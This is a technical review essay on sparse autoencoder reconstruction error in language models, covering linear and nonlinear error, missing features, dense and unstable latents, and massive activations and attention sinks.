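Average error curves do little to distinguish the three views. The error at each token is a vector with thousands of entries, and how it relates to the activation is more informative than its average size. Engels and colleagues studied that relation in 329 publicly available SAEs. A linear map of the activation predicted a large part of the error, and they concluded that much of the error consists of ordinary features that the SAEs had not yet learned. This conclusion is plausible, but these measurements alone are not enough to establish it.

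### Three regressions

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, whose SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B have 50 active latents per token. Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 and scored them on the other 97,000. This was enough data to prevent overfitting, because each activation has fewer than 5,000 entries.

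With e = x − x̂ for the error, a for a vector, P for a square matrix and s for a single number, the three regressions were as follows, leaving out the constant terms:

| What they predicted | Prediction | R² on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error, ‖e‖² | a·x | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| The error vector, e | Px | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| Squared length of a larger SAE's error | s × squared length of a smaller SAE's error | High, but lower for SAEs of very different widths |

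The length of the error was hardest to predict in the first and last few layers, and harder for wide, sparse SAEs than for others. The token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss all predicted the error's length much less well than the full activation did, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

The score for the error vector, which is the average R² over its entries, fell as width or L0 increased. Shi and colleagues warn that such an average can differ from the share of the total error variance that the map predicts. If one entry has an error variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1, the average R² is 0.5, but the map predicts 89% of the total variance. Engels and colleagues' summary that "about half" of the error vector is linearly predictable therefore refers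 to the average R² over entries.

The third regression shows that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. This pattern may extend beyond SAEs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compares SAEs with Lorsa, another sparse method, which decomposes attention layers. On about 10,000 tokens in three layers of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two methods' errors tended to be large on the same tokens. The paper suggests a mismatch that all sparse dictionaries share, with very rare features, dense components and nonlinear components as possible causes. An accident of one training run would not produce this agreement, but the agreement fits all three possible causes equally well.

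### Why the length of the error is predictable

A squared length is a quadratic function of a vector, so it is odd that a linear function predicts it so well. Engels and colleagues explain this by assuming that the error is a sparse sum of absent features:

e = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Suppose the directions yᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the activation. Then ‖e‖² = w₁² + w₂² + …. If each feature i is either off (wᵢ = 0) or on at a fixed strength (wᵢ = sᵢ), then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ. The squared length of the error is therefore s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …, which is a linear function of the activation, a·x with a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + ….

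Real features vary in strength and overlap slightly, so the prediction is only approximate. For a rare feature whose strength varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best linear prediction still has an R² of about 0.95, because most of the variance comes from the feature being on or off. Engels and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1. They report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the squared length, but calculating it from the distribution's moments gives 3/√11, or about 0.90, so their argument is stronger than they state.

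They also checked the argument on SAE reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, by training a probe to predict a reconstruction's squared length. The probe's component along each latent's direction roughly equaled that latent's average activation, as the derivation implies.

If the strength g of a dense signed component follows a normal distribution with mean 0, g and g² are uncorrelated, so a linear prediction of g² from g has an R² of 0. The high R² scores for linear predictions of the error's length therefore seem to favour absent features over dense structure.

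However, noise can also have a predictable length if some kinds of text are noisier than others. Suppose the error is Gaussian noise spread over 1,000 dimensions, with an average squared length of 1 in prose and 2 in computer code, and half the tokens are code. If one direction of the activation indicates whether the text is code, a linear probe predicts the squared length of the noise with an R² of 0.98, even though the error contains no features. The comparison with token identity and the other simple properties doesn't rule this out, because the kind of text is a property of the context.

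### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted vector Px the linear error and the rest, e − Px, the nonlinear error. Least squares makes the two uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after one adds the linear error to the SAE's reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − R²)

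Here R² is the share of the total error variance that the linear map predicts. An SAE with an FVU of 0.31 and an R² of 0.5 has a nonlinear FVU of 0.155. A wider SAE with an FVU of 0.22 and an R² of 0.3 has almost the same nonlinear FVU, 0.154.

This is roughly what happened in the layers with the most SAEs, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed L0, wider SAEs had smaller and less predictable error, while the nonlinear FVU stayed about constant, though it fell as L0 rose. For individual tokens in a sample of 100, the linear part of the error also shrank with width, while the nonlinear part mostly didn't. In four other layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but these layers have too few SAEs to be sure.

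Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60. Shi and colleagues give the fitted law for the total error as 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317), where m is the width. For the SAE with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, which puts the nonlinear FVU near 0.155. If it stays there, the law implies the following breakdown:

| Width | Total FVU | Linear error that width removes | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
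|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Infinite | 0.186 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.155 |

Engels and colleagues attribute one part of the error to absent features because it is the only part that shrinks as the SAE learns more. By these figures, absent features make up 40% of the error at 16,384 latents but only 15% at a million, where most of the error is nonlinear.

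The persistent linear part is much less certain. It is the small difference between an extrapolated floor and a rough estimate of the nonlinear error, so if either is off by 0.03, the linear part could double or vanish. As with the other scaling laws, a curve with a slightly slower decline and a lower floor would also fit the data.

### How the two parts differ

If the linear error consists mostly of features the original SAE lacks, a new SAE should find more in it than in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each part of the error of the 16,384-latent SAE, using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B scored the interpretability of 1,000 latents from each SAE, and the latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points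 higher on both strong and weak activations.

These differences point in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single starting SAE. The 41% that the second SAE explained is more striking, because a code with 60 active latents, picked from 16,384 random directions, captures only about 15% of noise spread evenly over the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. Unless the new SAEs were much less sparse than the original, the nonlinear error also has considerable structure.

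The length of the linear error was also easier to predict from the activation than the length of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of the model's features. But some of the difference in predictability follows from the definition of the linear error, because it is a linear function of the activation, and the activation's squared length was almost perfectly predictable.

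Shrinkage could produce linear error even if no features were missing. If every reconstruction had the right direction but was too short, the error would be a multiple of the activation. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But the linear error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so about a quarter of the linear error's squared length lies in the activation's direction.

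Even the 10% need not be shrinkage. A reconstruction that omits a part of the activation perpendicular to the rest is shorter than the activation, even if every latent has the right strength. Omitting 19% of the squared length makes it 10% shorter. O'Neill and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the rescaling of the reconstructions that minimises the error. For Gemma Scope SAEs the factor was close to 1, so there can be little shrinkage.

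The nonlinear part could plausibly come from the simple encoder. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit. At each step, this algorithm adds the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then readjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far. It used the same number of latents on each token as the original encoder. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU barely changed.

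Poor encoding therefore seems to cause little of the nonlinear error. Training could still contribute to it, because gradient pursuit uses the dictionary that training produced. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data, an SAE with too low an L0 learned directions that mixed features together, and a better encoder would not have separated them.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs on the components that add up to the layer 20 activation, such as the residual stream one layer earlier. These outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error, while the layer 20 reconstruction x̂ predicted 50% of the nonlinear error.

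### The nonlinear error comes from the SAE's output

That last figure looks impressive, but Engels and colleagues caution that the nonlinear error is partly a function of x̂. The relation is in fact exact. A linear map predicts x perfectly from x, so when one regresses x − x̂ on x, all of the remainder comes from x̂:

nonlinear error = (best linear prediction of x̂ from x) − x̂

The nonlinear error is the negative of the part of the SAE's output that is not a linear function of the activation. It need not be a nonlinear part of the activation. If a curved feature varied independently in its own subspace and the SAE ignored it completely, the feature would end up entirely in the linear error. Curved features can contribute to the nonlinear error only through the way the SAE represents them or through their overlap with features it does represent.

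Absent features can also cause nonlinear error, even in an SAE that makes no mistakes on the features it has learned. Suppose that an activation is a sum of sparse features that point evenly in all directions, and that the learned features account for a share α of the variance. The absent features then account for 1 − α. Both groups occupy the same dimensions, so a linear map can't tell them apart, and its best prediction of the error is (1 − α)x. The remainder is

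α × (absent part) − (1 − α) × (learned part)

and its variance is α²(1 − α) + (1 − α)²α = α(1 − α) of the total. For α = 0.7, the FVU is 0.30, the R² is 0.30 and the nonlinear FVU is 0.21. Everything in this activation is sparse and straight, yet most of the error counts as nonlinear.

This calculation probably explains the result of a synthetic test that Engels and colleagues report did not work. They built 4,000-dimensional activations from 100,000 random directions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated SAEs of different widths by leaving out different numbers of directions. They expected the share of variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear error together to stay constant as they left out more directions, but it followed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, as 1 − α(1 − α) does.

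Their method did work on more realistic data. They used the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope SAE as activations, so that they knew every feature, and passed these through the SAE again with some latents removed. They added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and separate Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to imitate mistakes on learned features. The linear error that extra width did not remove had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of activation noise and 0.10 with the amount of output noise. The nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of output noise and 0.14 with the amount of activation noise.

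Engels and colleagues infer that the linear error contains absent features and any dense component, while the nonlinear error comes mostly from mistakes on learned features. The second inference seems less safe, because the two synthetic tests disagree on whether absent features alone can produce nonlinear error. Gemma 2 9B doesn't match the evenly spread features either. As the total in the table falls from 0.311 to 0.219, α(1 − α) falls from 0.21 to 0.17, but the measured nonlinear FVU was lower and nearly constant. A linear map evidently separates learned from absent features better in real activations than in random ones, perhaps because frequent and rare features tend to lie in different directions.

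### An absent feature or a dropped subspace

The linear error could therefore come from features that the dictionary lacks or from a dense subspace that the SAE leaves out. A single regression can't distinguish these. For example, if activations have two entries, an SAE might reconstruct the first perfectly and ignore the second. The second entry could be a rare feature, with a value of 1 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the others, or a dense signed quantity, normally distributed with the same variance, 0.0475. In both cases the error is (0, x₂), apart from a constant, and the matrix that deletes the first entry and keeps the second predicts it perfectly.

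Widening the SAE would distinguish the two cases. For the rare feature, one new latent along the second axis removes the error and adds 0.05 to L0. The dense quantity needs an antipodal pair of latents, which removes 97% of the error with thresholds of half a standard deviation but adds 0.62 to L0, about twelve times as much. At a fixed L0, those activations are no longer available for other features, so the best SAE may leave out the dense quantity at every width.

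A dense component with only one or a few directions needn't remain in the error, though. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs with at least two active latents can reconstruct a single signed direction with zero error. A persistent linear error is more likely to come from a component spread over hundreds of directions. In the setting that Ma and colleagues analyse, a sparse code loses most of those directions.

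By this criterion, most of the linear error in Gemma 2 9B seems to come from features that the SAE lacks. According to the fitted law, widening the 16,384-latent SAE would eventually remove about 80% of its linear error. The remaining 20% may come from a dense subspace that the SAE drops. However, error also falls with width when new latents tile manifolds that the SAE already represents, so a decline in error alone doesn't show that wider SAEs find new features.

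### What wider SAEs add

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and added latents from the wider SAEs to the narrower ones. Adding a latent should reduce the error if it contributes something the narrower SAE lacks, and increase the error if it duplicates existing latents, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice.

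Whether a latent reduced the error depended mainly on how closely its direction matched that of its nearest neighbour in the narrower SAE. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7, which Leask and colleagues call novel latents, usually reduced it. In their second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel compared with the SAE half its size. Between two SAEs of the same width, only about 6% of latents fell below 0.7, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43%.

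One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error is 0.77 higher than the larger one's where this latent is active, and 0.48 higher where it is inactive. The same pattern appeared on average across all 657 novel latents, as one would expect if the smaller SAE's error contained the features they represent.

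Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% reduction from doubling the width. This somewhat overstates their contribution, because the combined SAE also has more active latents per token. The rest of the reduction came from latents that refine or recombine existing ones. Leask and colleagues found a similar split when comparing two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, though there they used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.4.

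A latent with a low cosine similarity to existing latents doesn't necessarily represent a new feature, because it may be a combination of them. An equal combination of three perpendicular latents has a similarity of only 0.58 with each. Such combinations are common in wide SAEs. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs, it explained 55% of their variance with about four active latents per direction. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. A latent's effect on the error is therefore better evidence that a feature was missing than its cosine similarity is.

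Most of these SAEs are tiny by current standards, but much larger ones also lack features that the model plausibly has. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the model could list every London borough but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

### What specialised SAEs add

Training on text from one field should also recover missing features, if they are rare in general text and common in that field. The cleanest test keeps an existing SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE on its errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues did this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), adding 1,024 latents, about five of which were active per token. Their original SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on educational web text, and they also used a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B.

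| Text | Model | Variance explained before | After | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 70.2% | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Russian | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 71.3% | 16% |
| UN debates | Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 75.6% | 27% |

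Five more active latents would reduce the error slightly whatever they represented, but not by a third. On general text, the new latents raised L0 by at most about one, compared with about five in their own field, and changed the variance explained by less than 1%. If they had captured a dense component common to all text, they would have been about equally active on both kinds of text. Part of the gain may still come from something simple, such as a latent that fires on every Russian token and corrects the average error in Russian, which would also be a missing feature, but only one rather than hundreds.

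The evidence from the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues is more mixed. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, as expected if the medical SAEs had learned features that Gemma Scope lacks. But their nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. The total error is smaller, but the higher nonlinear FVU means that its nonlinear part grew, so specialised training replaced some of the linear error with nonlinear error.

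Learning absent features perfectly should not have that effect. The new latents may be inaccurate, because 49 million training tokens are very few for dictionaries with up to a million latents. If that explains the effect, this part of the nonlinear error is a training defect.

These experiments show that SAE errors contain features the SAE is missing, including a great many in specialised text, but they can't show how much of the error on general text comes from missing features. That share could be large, because general text mixes many fields, each with its own rare features. However, none of the six small SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained made any real difference on general text.

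### Tests that could settle the matter

The SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on the linear error could already provide part of the answer. If the linear error consists of absent features, most of that SAE's latents should fire rarely and have recognisable subjects. If it is a dropped dense subspace, the latents that explain most of the variance should fire on a large share of tokens.

If an SAE dropped an r-dimensional subspace and reconstructed everything else, the matrix P would have r singular values near 1 and the rest near 0. If the missing features were instead spread evenly over all directions, every singular value would be 1 − α. Real activations will fall between these extremes, but a sharp drop after the first few hundred singular values would be strong evidence for a dense subspace.

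A more compute-intensive test would be to train SAEs of several widths to convergence at the same L0, with and without a dense channel like the one Deng and colleagues added next to an SAE, and measure the linear error of each. If the channel carries a dense component, it should reduce the error by about the same amount at every width. If it only compensates for features missing from the dictionary, the reduction should shrink as wider dictionaries learn those features. The widths would have to span much more than a factor of eight, and the channel's dimensions would have to count toward L0.

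The nonlinear error needs a different experiment because it depends on the SAE's own output. One could train several SAEs with different seeds and compare the direction as well as the size of their nonlinear error vectors on each token. If the directions differ, the errors are specific to individual training runs, and averaging the reconstructions of two SAEs would cut the variance of the nonlinear part by up to half. Nearly identical vectors would suggest that the error comes from the activations or from a bias common to all the runs. Repeating the comparison on artificial activations with known, purely sparse features would show how much agreement to expect from superposition alone.

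## Whether dense latents come from the activations or from the objective

Sun and colleagues deleted the directions of existing dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned very few dense latents. If the training objective produced dense latents from whatever activations it received, the new SAE would have learned them in other directions. The result ties dense latents to a particular subspace of the activations, but it is much weaker evidence about what that subspace contains.

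### Deleting the subspace and training again

Sun and colleagues ran this experiment on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on a billion tokens of web text and collected the decoder directions of its dense latents. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the activation without the subspace is

x′ = x − UUᵀx

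They trained a second SAE on x′. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations and trained a third SAE on the result. They then repeated the procedure with 32,768 latents.

At both widths, the SAE trained on x′ had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. Sun and colleagues plot the frequency distributions without giving counts, and describe the result as virtually no dense latents. A 2025 workshop paper with almost the same title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that no new dense latents appeared. It probably belongs to the same line of work, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

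The result is more informative because a TopK SAE has the same number of active latents per token after the deletion. Suppose 100 dense latents each fire on 15% of tokens, which accounts for 15 activations per token on average. Once their subspace is gone, the new SAE could use those 15 activations for new dense latents. If it spreads them over the whole dictionary instead, they add an average of only 0.09 percentage points to each latent's firing frequency. The second SAE evidently did something close to this, so the objective doesn't produce dense latents on every set of activations.

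The experiment covers only the last layer. The middle layers have a different dense subspace, and nobody has reported the same test for them.

### Longer training, other widths and other L0

Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 training steps. Dense latents are therefore unlikely to be a sign of unfinished training, but a biased objective would also produce a stable number once training had converged.

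There is less evidence on width and L0. The ablation gave the same pattern at two widths, but one is only twice the other. The check across several widths and L0 values covered only latents aligned with PC1, at layer 12. L0 clearly affects the number of dense latents in general, since the sparsest Gemma SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues had almost none. Even if the subspace is a property of the model, the number of latents an SAE uses to represent it depends on L0.

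### What the control leaves open

The control deleted the same number of latents, but Sun and colleagues don't report how much variance each deletion removed, and the two amounts could be very different.

Suppose again that there are 100 dense latents, roughly the number in the Gemma Scope SAE for this layer. If they form 50 antipodal pairs, they span only about 50 of the 2,304 dimensions. The control's 100 rare latents, whose directions are nearly perpendicular, span about 100. If the variance were spread evenly across dimensions, deleting the control's span would remove about 4% of it, compared with about 2% for the dense latents' span.

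But variance is spread very unevenly. One antipodal pair usually reconstructs most of PC1, and Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 78% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. PC1's share can be much smaller in a model's last layer, but the dense deletion may still have removed several times as much variance as the control.

Lower total variance wouldn't by itself eliminate dense latents, because shrinking every activation by the same factor only rescales the best TopK code. The more serious alternative is that an SAE learns dense latents wherever a few directions hold much of the variance. Deleting those directions leaves the remaining variance spread more evenly, so no single latent is worth using on most tokens. If so, dense latents would still reflect the activations, but only their variance, and the subspace would not need to have a function in the model.

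A better control would delete other directions with the same total variance and, if possible, the same number of dimensions. If the dense subspace holds too much variance to match exactly, one could delete the leading principal components after removing their overlap with it. If dense latents still appeared, they would depend on something more specific than high variance. Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents don't lie mainly in the top five principal components, which suggests the same thing, but five is a small number compared with a subspace of perhaps 50 dimensions.

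### The same subspace with different latents

Separate evidence comes from *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which reports that SAEs trained with different seeds learned nearly the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents.

These two findings are compatible because sparsity barely constrains the choice of axes within a dense subspace. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same 50-dimensional subspace, each with 50 antipodal pairs along perpendicular axes, but one set of axes is randomly rotated relative to the other. For a typical latent in one SAE, the closest latent in the other has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Researchers usually require at least 0.7 to count two latents as the same, so hardly any latents would match.

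SAEs trained from different seeds have similar dense subspaces, so the subspace is unlikely to be an accident of initialization. However, all the seeds share an objective, and if that objective favors high-variance directions, it would do so in every run. Comparing the dense subspaces of TopK, JumpReLU and L1-trained SAEs would be a stronger test of whether the subspace comes from the activations.

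The differences between individual latents weaken the catalogue of dense latents, because it relies on a single SAE for each layer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a latent that tracks sentence position in one SAE could correspond to a mixture of sentence and paragraph position in another. The causal results are less affected, because if deleting a direction changes the model's confidence, the model uses something along that direction, whether or not another SAE would have a latent there.

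The decoder's constant c adds another arbitrary choice. Both papers found dense latents whose directions are unusually similar to c. Along such a direction, c sets the point where activity switches from one latent in an antipodal pair to the other. Moving that point changes which tokens activate which latent, so the boundary between the two latents need not correspond to any boundary in the model.

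Not all dense latents vary so much between SAEs. Gao and colleagues recognised the same position, first-token and repetition latents in several SAEs for GPT-2 small. They identified these latents by inspection, which is less strict than a cosine threshold, but some dense directions are probably distinct from the rest. The first-token latent, for example, takes nearly the same large value at every first token. A quantity with such an unusual distribution is harder to mix with others than one that varies smoothly around zero.

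### Ninety-six SAEs on the same activations

Sparse latents also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of unshared latents.

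They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About half of the latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%).

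A latent's decoder direction largely determines whether it is unstable. A linear classifier given only decoder directions identified the unstable latents with an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. It did almost as well on an SAE trained from a different seed. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. The unstable latents therefore occupy roughly the same region in each run, but each run divides that region differently.

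The region is large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses. It was between 450 and 500 for the unstable latents and about 620 for the stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

The unstable latents are also not dense. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The study therefore supports the workshop paper's claim only by analogy, because it shows that real SAEs can have a reproducible subspace with irreproducible latents, but in latents whose profile is nearly the opposite of that of dense latents. The stable latents' higher average firing rate does not contradict the workshop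 paper either, since a few dense latents hardly affect an average over thousands.

Instability also depends strongly on the objective:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% |

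The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 but had a third as many unstable latents, so instability is not simply a consequence of good reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that small changes to the TopK architecture and training procedure improved both stability and reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, however, the unstable share first fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Increasing the SAE's width reduced the unstable share in two of the three GPT-2 layers tested, but raised it slightly in the third. In one layer of Pythia 160M, it raised the share from 6% to 47%.

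They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there, so the reproducible directions come from what the model learned. Automatic interpretability scores could still be high for the random model, which is another reason to be cautious about the scores that favour removing dense latents.

### How rare features can make a subspace dense

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example to explain how a region can be reproducible when its latents are not. The example unintentionally illustrates the main gap in the ablation experiment. They defined 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and their directions matched the true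 features poorly, though the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

Each feature in this example is sparse, present in only 8% of samples. But the plane is dense, because a sample contains 1.6 of its features on average, and about 84% of samples contain at least one.

An SAE could represent these features correctly with 20 latents, of which 1.6 would be active on average. It could also reconstruct the plane exactly with four latents, arranged as two antipodal pairs along any perpendicular axes. At most two of the four would be active at once, with an average of 1.7. The 20-latent code is barely sparser and uses 16 more dictionary entries. In the four-latent code, each latent would fire on about 40% of samples.

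The ablation experiment would give the same result on this SAE as on Gemma 2 2B. Deleting the plane would eliminate the dense latents, but deleting the span of four rare latents elsewhere would not. The plane would also recur across seeds while the dense latents rotated within it. The evidence so far therefore can't distinguish a subspace of dense features from one shared by many rare features. Sun and colleagues accept that some of their dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and leave the distinction as an open problem.

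Width could help separate the two cases, because a wider SAE has more entries for the rare features. But in this example the saving in active latents is so small that a TopK SAE might keep the dense code at any width. An L1 penalty discourages the dense code more strongly because, as with tiling a circle, one latent that points along a feature needs less total strength than two latents along the axes. This may partly explain why L1-trained SAEs have so few unstable latents.

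### Why a different penalty also removes them

A penalty that rises with firing frequency removes most dense latents even though the activations are unchanged. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, because both follow from the condition under which a latent fires. Firing lowers the loss only if it removes more squared error than the penalty adds. The activations determine how much squared error a latent can remove, and the objective determines the penalty. Deleting the subspace leaves almost no squared error to remove, while the quadratic-frequency penalty adds more to the loss per firing for latents that fire often. Either change prevents a latent from becoming dense, so dense latents need both a component that is strong on many tokens and an objective that allows one latent to represent it on all of them.

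Deletion removes the component from the data, whereas the penalty leaves it there, so the SAE has to divide it among rarer latents or leave it in the error. Smith and colleagues' reconstruction became only slightly worse at a given L0, which suggests that rarer latents came to represent most of the component. One could check this by measuring how well their SAE reconstructs the dense subspace of an ordinary SAE trained on the same activations.

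The division might recover the features that the dense latents had mixed together, if the subspace holds such a blend, but it would be arbitrary if the subspace holds dense features. Smith and colleagues think that some frequent latents may be pathological and others legitimate. In line with this, some of the more frequent latents that remained under the new penalty were interpretable, though interpretability generally fell with frequency.

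### A test for a blend

Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the hidden features in their artificial example. They selected samples with exactly one active unstable latent and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has represented everything else correctly, the result is the true feature. They clustered the resulting vectors and replaced the unstable latents' directions with the cluster centres, which were much closer to the true features. The method required knowing the number of hidden features, and retraining the encoder with the new directions fixed didn't improve reconstruction.

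It would not transfer easily to dense latents, because several are usually active at once. If 100 latents each fired independently on 10% of tokens, only about 1 token in 3,400 would have exactly one active latent.

A more practical test would project each activation onto the dense subspace and train wide SAEs on only the resulting 50 or so coordinates, with several seeds and an L1 penalty to discourage rotated axes. The same kind of SAE would also need to be trained on random, normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance. This comparison is essential because in 50 dimensions the best of 16,384 random directions already captures about 27% of a noise vector's squared length.

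If the subspace holds a blend, the SAEs should reconstruct the real data much better than the random data at the same L0, using latents that fire rarely and recur across seeds. If it holds dense features, the SAEs should either reconstruct the real data no better than the random data or do better by using latents that still fire often. A curved feature could also produce good reconstruction with latents that fire rarely, but latents from different seeds would probably lie at different points on the curve.

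The test would work best if only a few of the blended features were present at a time. In the artificial plane, a third of the samples contain exactly one of the 20 features, so those samples fall on 20 points. When dozens of independent features overlap on every token, their sum approaches a normal distribution, and researchers can no longer tell from activations alone whether the subspace holds a few dense features or many rare ones. They would then have to change a candidate feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected for that feature.

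## Massive activations: a real dense direction that sparse training represents badly

Researchers know more about the first principal component (PC1) than about any other direction that SAEs represent with dense latents, including how language models produce it and what the models use it for. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan measured how SAEs represent it in ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers, and SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly. But in most of the models, SAEs trained with different seeds used almost entirely different latents to reconstruct it, and those latents ranked among the most important in their dictionaries.

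### Where the direction comes from

PC1 dominates because of massive activations, a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest value in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in only two dimensions of that model, the same two for every text, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly after layer 2, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few.

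The model depends on these values but not on their variation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-13B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 4.9 to 5,729. Setting the values to their averages instead left perplexity at 4.9.

The constants give attention heads somewhere to put unneeded weight. A head's weights over the tokens it can attend to must add up to one, even if none of those tokens is relevant. The head can put the surplus on a token that contributes little to its output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) links sinks to this constraint.

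Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* how massive activations mark these tokens. One or two early feed-forward blocks write the large values. The RMSNorm step before each later attention layer then shrinks these tokens' other values to almost zero. As a result, the attention heads receive nearly the same vector for every token with massive activations, whatever the text, so a head can learn to attend to that vector by default.

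The extreme size seems to be a side effect of the architecture. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step after each block, its largest value was 520, compared with 3,818 without it. Their measure of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better.

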